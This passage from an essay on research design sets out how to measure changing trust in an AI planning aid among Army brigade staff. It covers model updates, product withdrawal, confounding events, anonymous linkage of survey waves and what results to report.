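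Military users may not get each model that quickly, but the Pentagon's January memorandum calls for the latest models to reach them within 30 days of public release. A staff that uses only one of those two developers' models could therefore have had six to eight new ones during the study, although some releases are smaller or cheaper versions that wouldn't replace the main model.

Users can get a new tool long after it is announced. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the product on 9 February, but *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that users got it, along with Grok, on 31 August. A researcher who dated the change from the announcement would have been wrong by almost seven months.

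The study should therefore log the aid's configuration, including the model, its instructions and the documents it draws on. Bell's staff gave their tools joint, Army and division doctrine, and a new edition of any of these could change the answers. At each update, the software team runs the same 50 test problems. If the aid gets 40 right before the update and 47 after it, a rise in trust is probably deserved.

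Researchers then have two options. The simpler is to freeze the model version for the whole study, so that any change in trust comes from the people and their experience. But a nine-month freeze conflicts with the Pentagon's policy, may leave security faults unfixed, and produces findings about a model that few people still use.

The other option is to let the software change and include the change in the analysis. The brigade freezes the aid from two weeks before each exercise until the questionnaire after it, and updates it only between these freezes. A lottery gives half the staff sections each major update two weeks before the rest, and both halves answer a one-question rating at the end of those two weeks. The difference between the two halves' ratings estimates the effect of the update. The brigade may object that sections on different versions will produce inconsistent documents, which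 is a good reason not to stagger updates during an exercise. For most brigades, this option is more realistic than a nine-month freeze.

With eight updates, a separate step for each would leave too little data to estimate any of them well. The growth model should include a step only when the main model changes, and researchers should decide what counts as such a change before they see the ratings.

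Sometimes the software is withdrawn. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed within six months. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that some users were delaying the switch, others were preparing to return to Claude if the dispute ended, and some work had gone back to Excel. An IT contractor complained that operators had only just become comfortable with AI. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, swapping the model takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer.

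If this happened in month 4, the study would continue with a new baseline for the replacement. Participants would rate both products for at least one wave, because a low rating for the new one may partly reflect regret for the old one. Researchers would also check the logs, because a participant who is quietly still using the old product may be answering questions about the new one.

### Harder exercises and outside news

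Trust may fall in the second exercise because the aid has become worse, the staff have learned its limits, or the exercise is harder. In the April exercise, the opposing force launched three chemical attacks, and the intelligence section received more than 25,000 reports from drones and other sources in ten days. Almost any aid would have looked better in a quieter exercise three months later.

The standard task's difficulty stays the same, so if trust falls during the second exercise but the standard-task rating two days later doesn't, the exercise is the likelier cause. Researchers should also record workload, hours of sleep and the number of orders produced. The two brigades should face the same scenario if possible.

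News of outside events can reach users and non-users alike. The video of an F-16 saving an unconscious student spread through the whole pilot community, and a publicised failure of a planning aid would probably spread as quickly. Brigade B would hear about it too, so comparing the brigades removes the part of the reaction that users and non-users share. The remaining difference is harder to interpret. Users know the aid, so they may dismiss a story that alarms non-users, but they also depend on it, so they may take the story more seriously.

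A researcher should keep a dated list of such events and send an extra one-question survey within two days of any major event. Each monthly survey should also ask what people have heard about the aid. The Anthropic dispute shows how quickly the news can change. A district judge ruled against the Pentagon's designation in late August 2026, and Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported the opposite decision on 25 September. Surveys on 1 September and 1 October would have reached people in different moods, even with no change in the software.

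If a publicised failure and a software update fall in the same week, researchers can't separate their effects on trust using Brigade A's ratings. The staggered update lets them do so, because both halves of the staff hear about the failure but only one half has the new version.

### Linking answers without exposing anyone

Researchers have to link each person's answers over time without letting superiors see them. An officer who thinks a colonel will read the ratings has a reason to rate the colonel's preferred tool highly. *The Airman's Edge Project* cites evidence that military personnel under-report suicidal thoughts when their answers identify them. Trust in software is a less sensitive subject, but the same caution probably applies.

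A common solution is a self-generated code, which participants recreate at every wave from facts about themselves. Russell and Russell (2019) used one in *The evolution of mental health outcomes across a combat deployment cycle*, which followed a Guam Army National Guard unit of 585 people before, during and after its deployment to Afghanistan. The code combined the last letter of the mother's maiden name, the first letter of the birthplace, the day and year of birth, and the first digit of the birth month.

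The three surveys received 526, 571 and 472 responses, but Russell and Russell could link only 248 people across all three. If the unit consisted of the same 585 people throughout, 59, 14 and 113 of them did not respond to the respective surveys, so at least 585 − 186 = 399 people responded every time. The linking therefore lost at least 151 of those 399 people, or 38 per cent. The team switched to a multilevel model, which does not require a response from every person in every survey.

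Other projects have had higher match rates, with *The Airman's Edge Project* citing rates of up to 92.7 per cent. Allowing for typing errors helps. *Prosocial correlates of transformative experiences at secular multi-day mass gatherings* accepted codes that were at least 80 per cent alike if age and gender also matched. Its codes had seven characters, so a code with one wrong character (86 per cent alike) could still match, but one with two (71 per cent) could not. *Effects of the ACT OUT! Social Issue Theater Program on Social-Emotional Competence* cites research that found no agreed best method, and notes that such codes work better within small units.

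Self-generated codes also protect people least in small units. Anyone with the Guam unit's personnel files could have worked out most of its codes from dates of birth. A survey of American veterans avoided that danger by printing codes that many people shared, for example one for everyone over 50 with four years in the Army and a disability benefit. *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate* describes how these codes attach background facts to an answer without identifying anyone. But a shared code can't show which answers came from the same person, so it can't be used to link waves.

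For a brigade staff, random study numbers are safer. Corga da Silva and colleagues recommend assigning them at enrolment, after having to match people by hand because they wrote their names differently on different forms. The illustrative study would do it as follows:

- A university outside the chain of command gives each participant a card with a random number, and keeps the list of names and numbers apart from the answers. If someone loses the card, the university can replace it.
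- The software team replaces usernames with study numbers before the researchers get the logs.
- Participants answer on their own devices or on paper in sealed envelopes, and no superior learns who refused.
- Superiors see results only for groups of at least ten people, and never for groups that overlap.
- The university destroys the list of names when the study ends.

The rule about overlap matters because averages for overlapping groups can reveal one person's rating. Suppose a report gives an average rating of 4.5 for a section of ten and 4.7 for the nine men in it. The only woman's rating must be 10 × 4.5 − 9 × 4.7 = 2.7, and everyone in the section knows who she is.

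The researchers can't promise that use of the aid will stay private, because the employer owns the system. The Pentagon's memorandum makes usage figures a basis for future funding, so some officers may open the aid just to be counted. The study should therefore give more weight to outputs that officers accept and edit than to log-ins. Before anyone signs up, the researchers should explain what they would have to report, such as classified material pasted into an unclassified tool.

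### The minimum to report

The published Air Force summary describes F-16 pilots' trust only in words, and the Fort Carson paper gives one average per role for a whole month. Other researchers can't combine either with their own results. A study of this kind should publish at least the following:

- the number of people who started, answered at each wave and could be linked, with the reasons why others left
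- the mean and standard deviation at each wave for each group, and the correlations between waves, which others need to plan their sample sizes
- the exact wording of the questions and the ends of the scale
- how much people had used the aid by each wave, in hours or tasks as well as months, and whether they had a choice
- which tasks they used it for, and how often it was right
- the dates of all waves, exercises, serious faults, software versions and major outside events
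- the statistical model, and the main result under at least two assumptions about the missing answers
- a plot with one line per person, if the group is large enough to hide who is who
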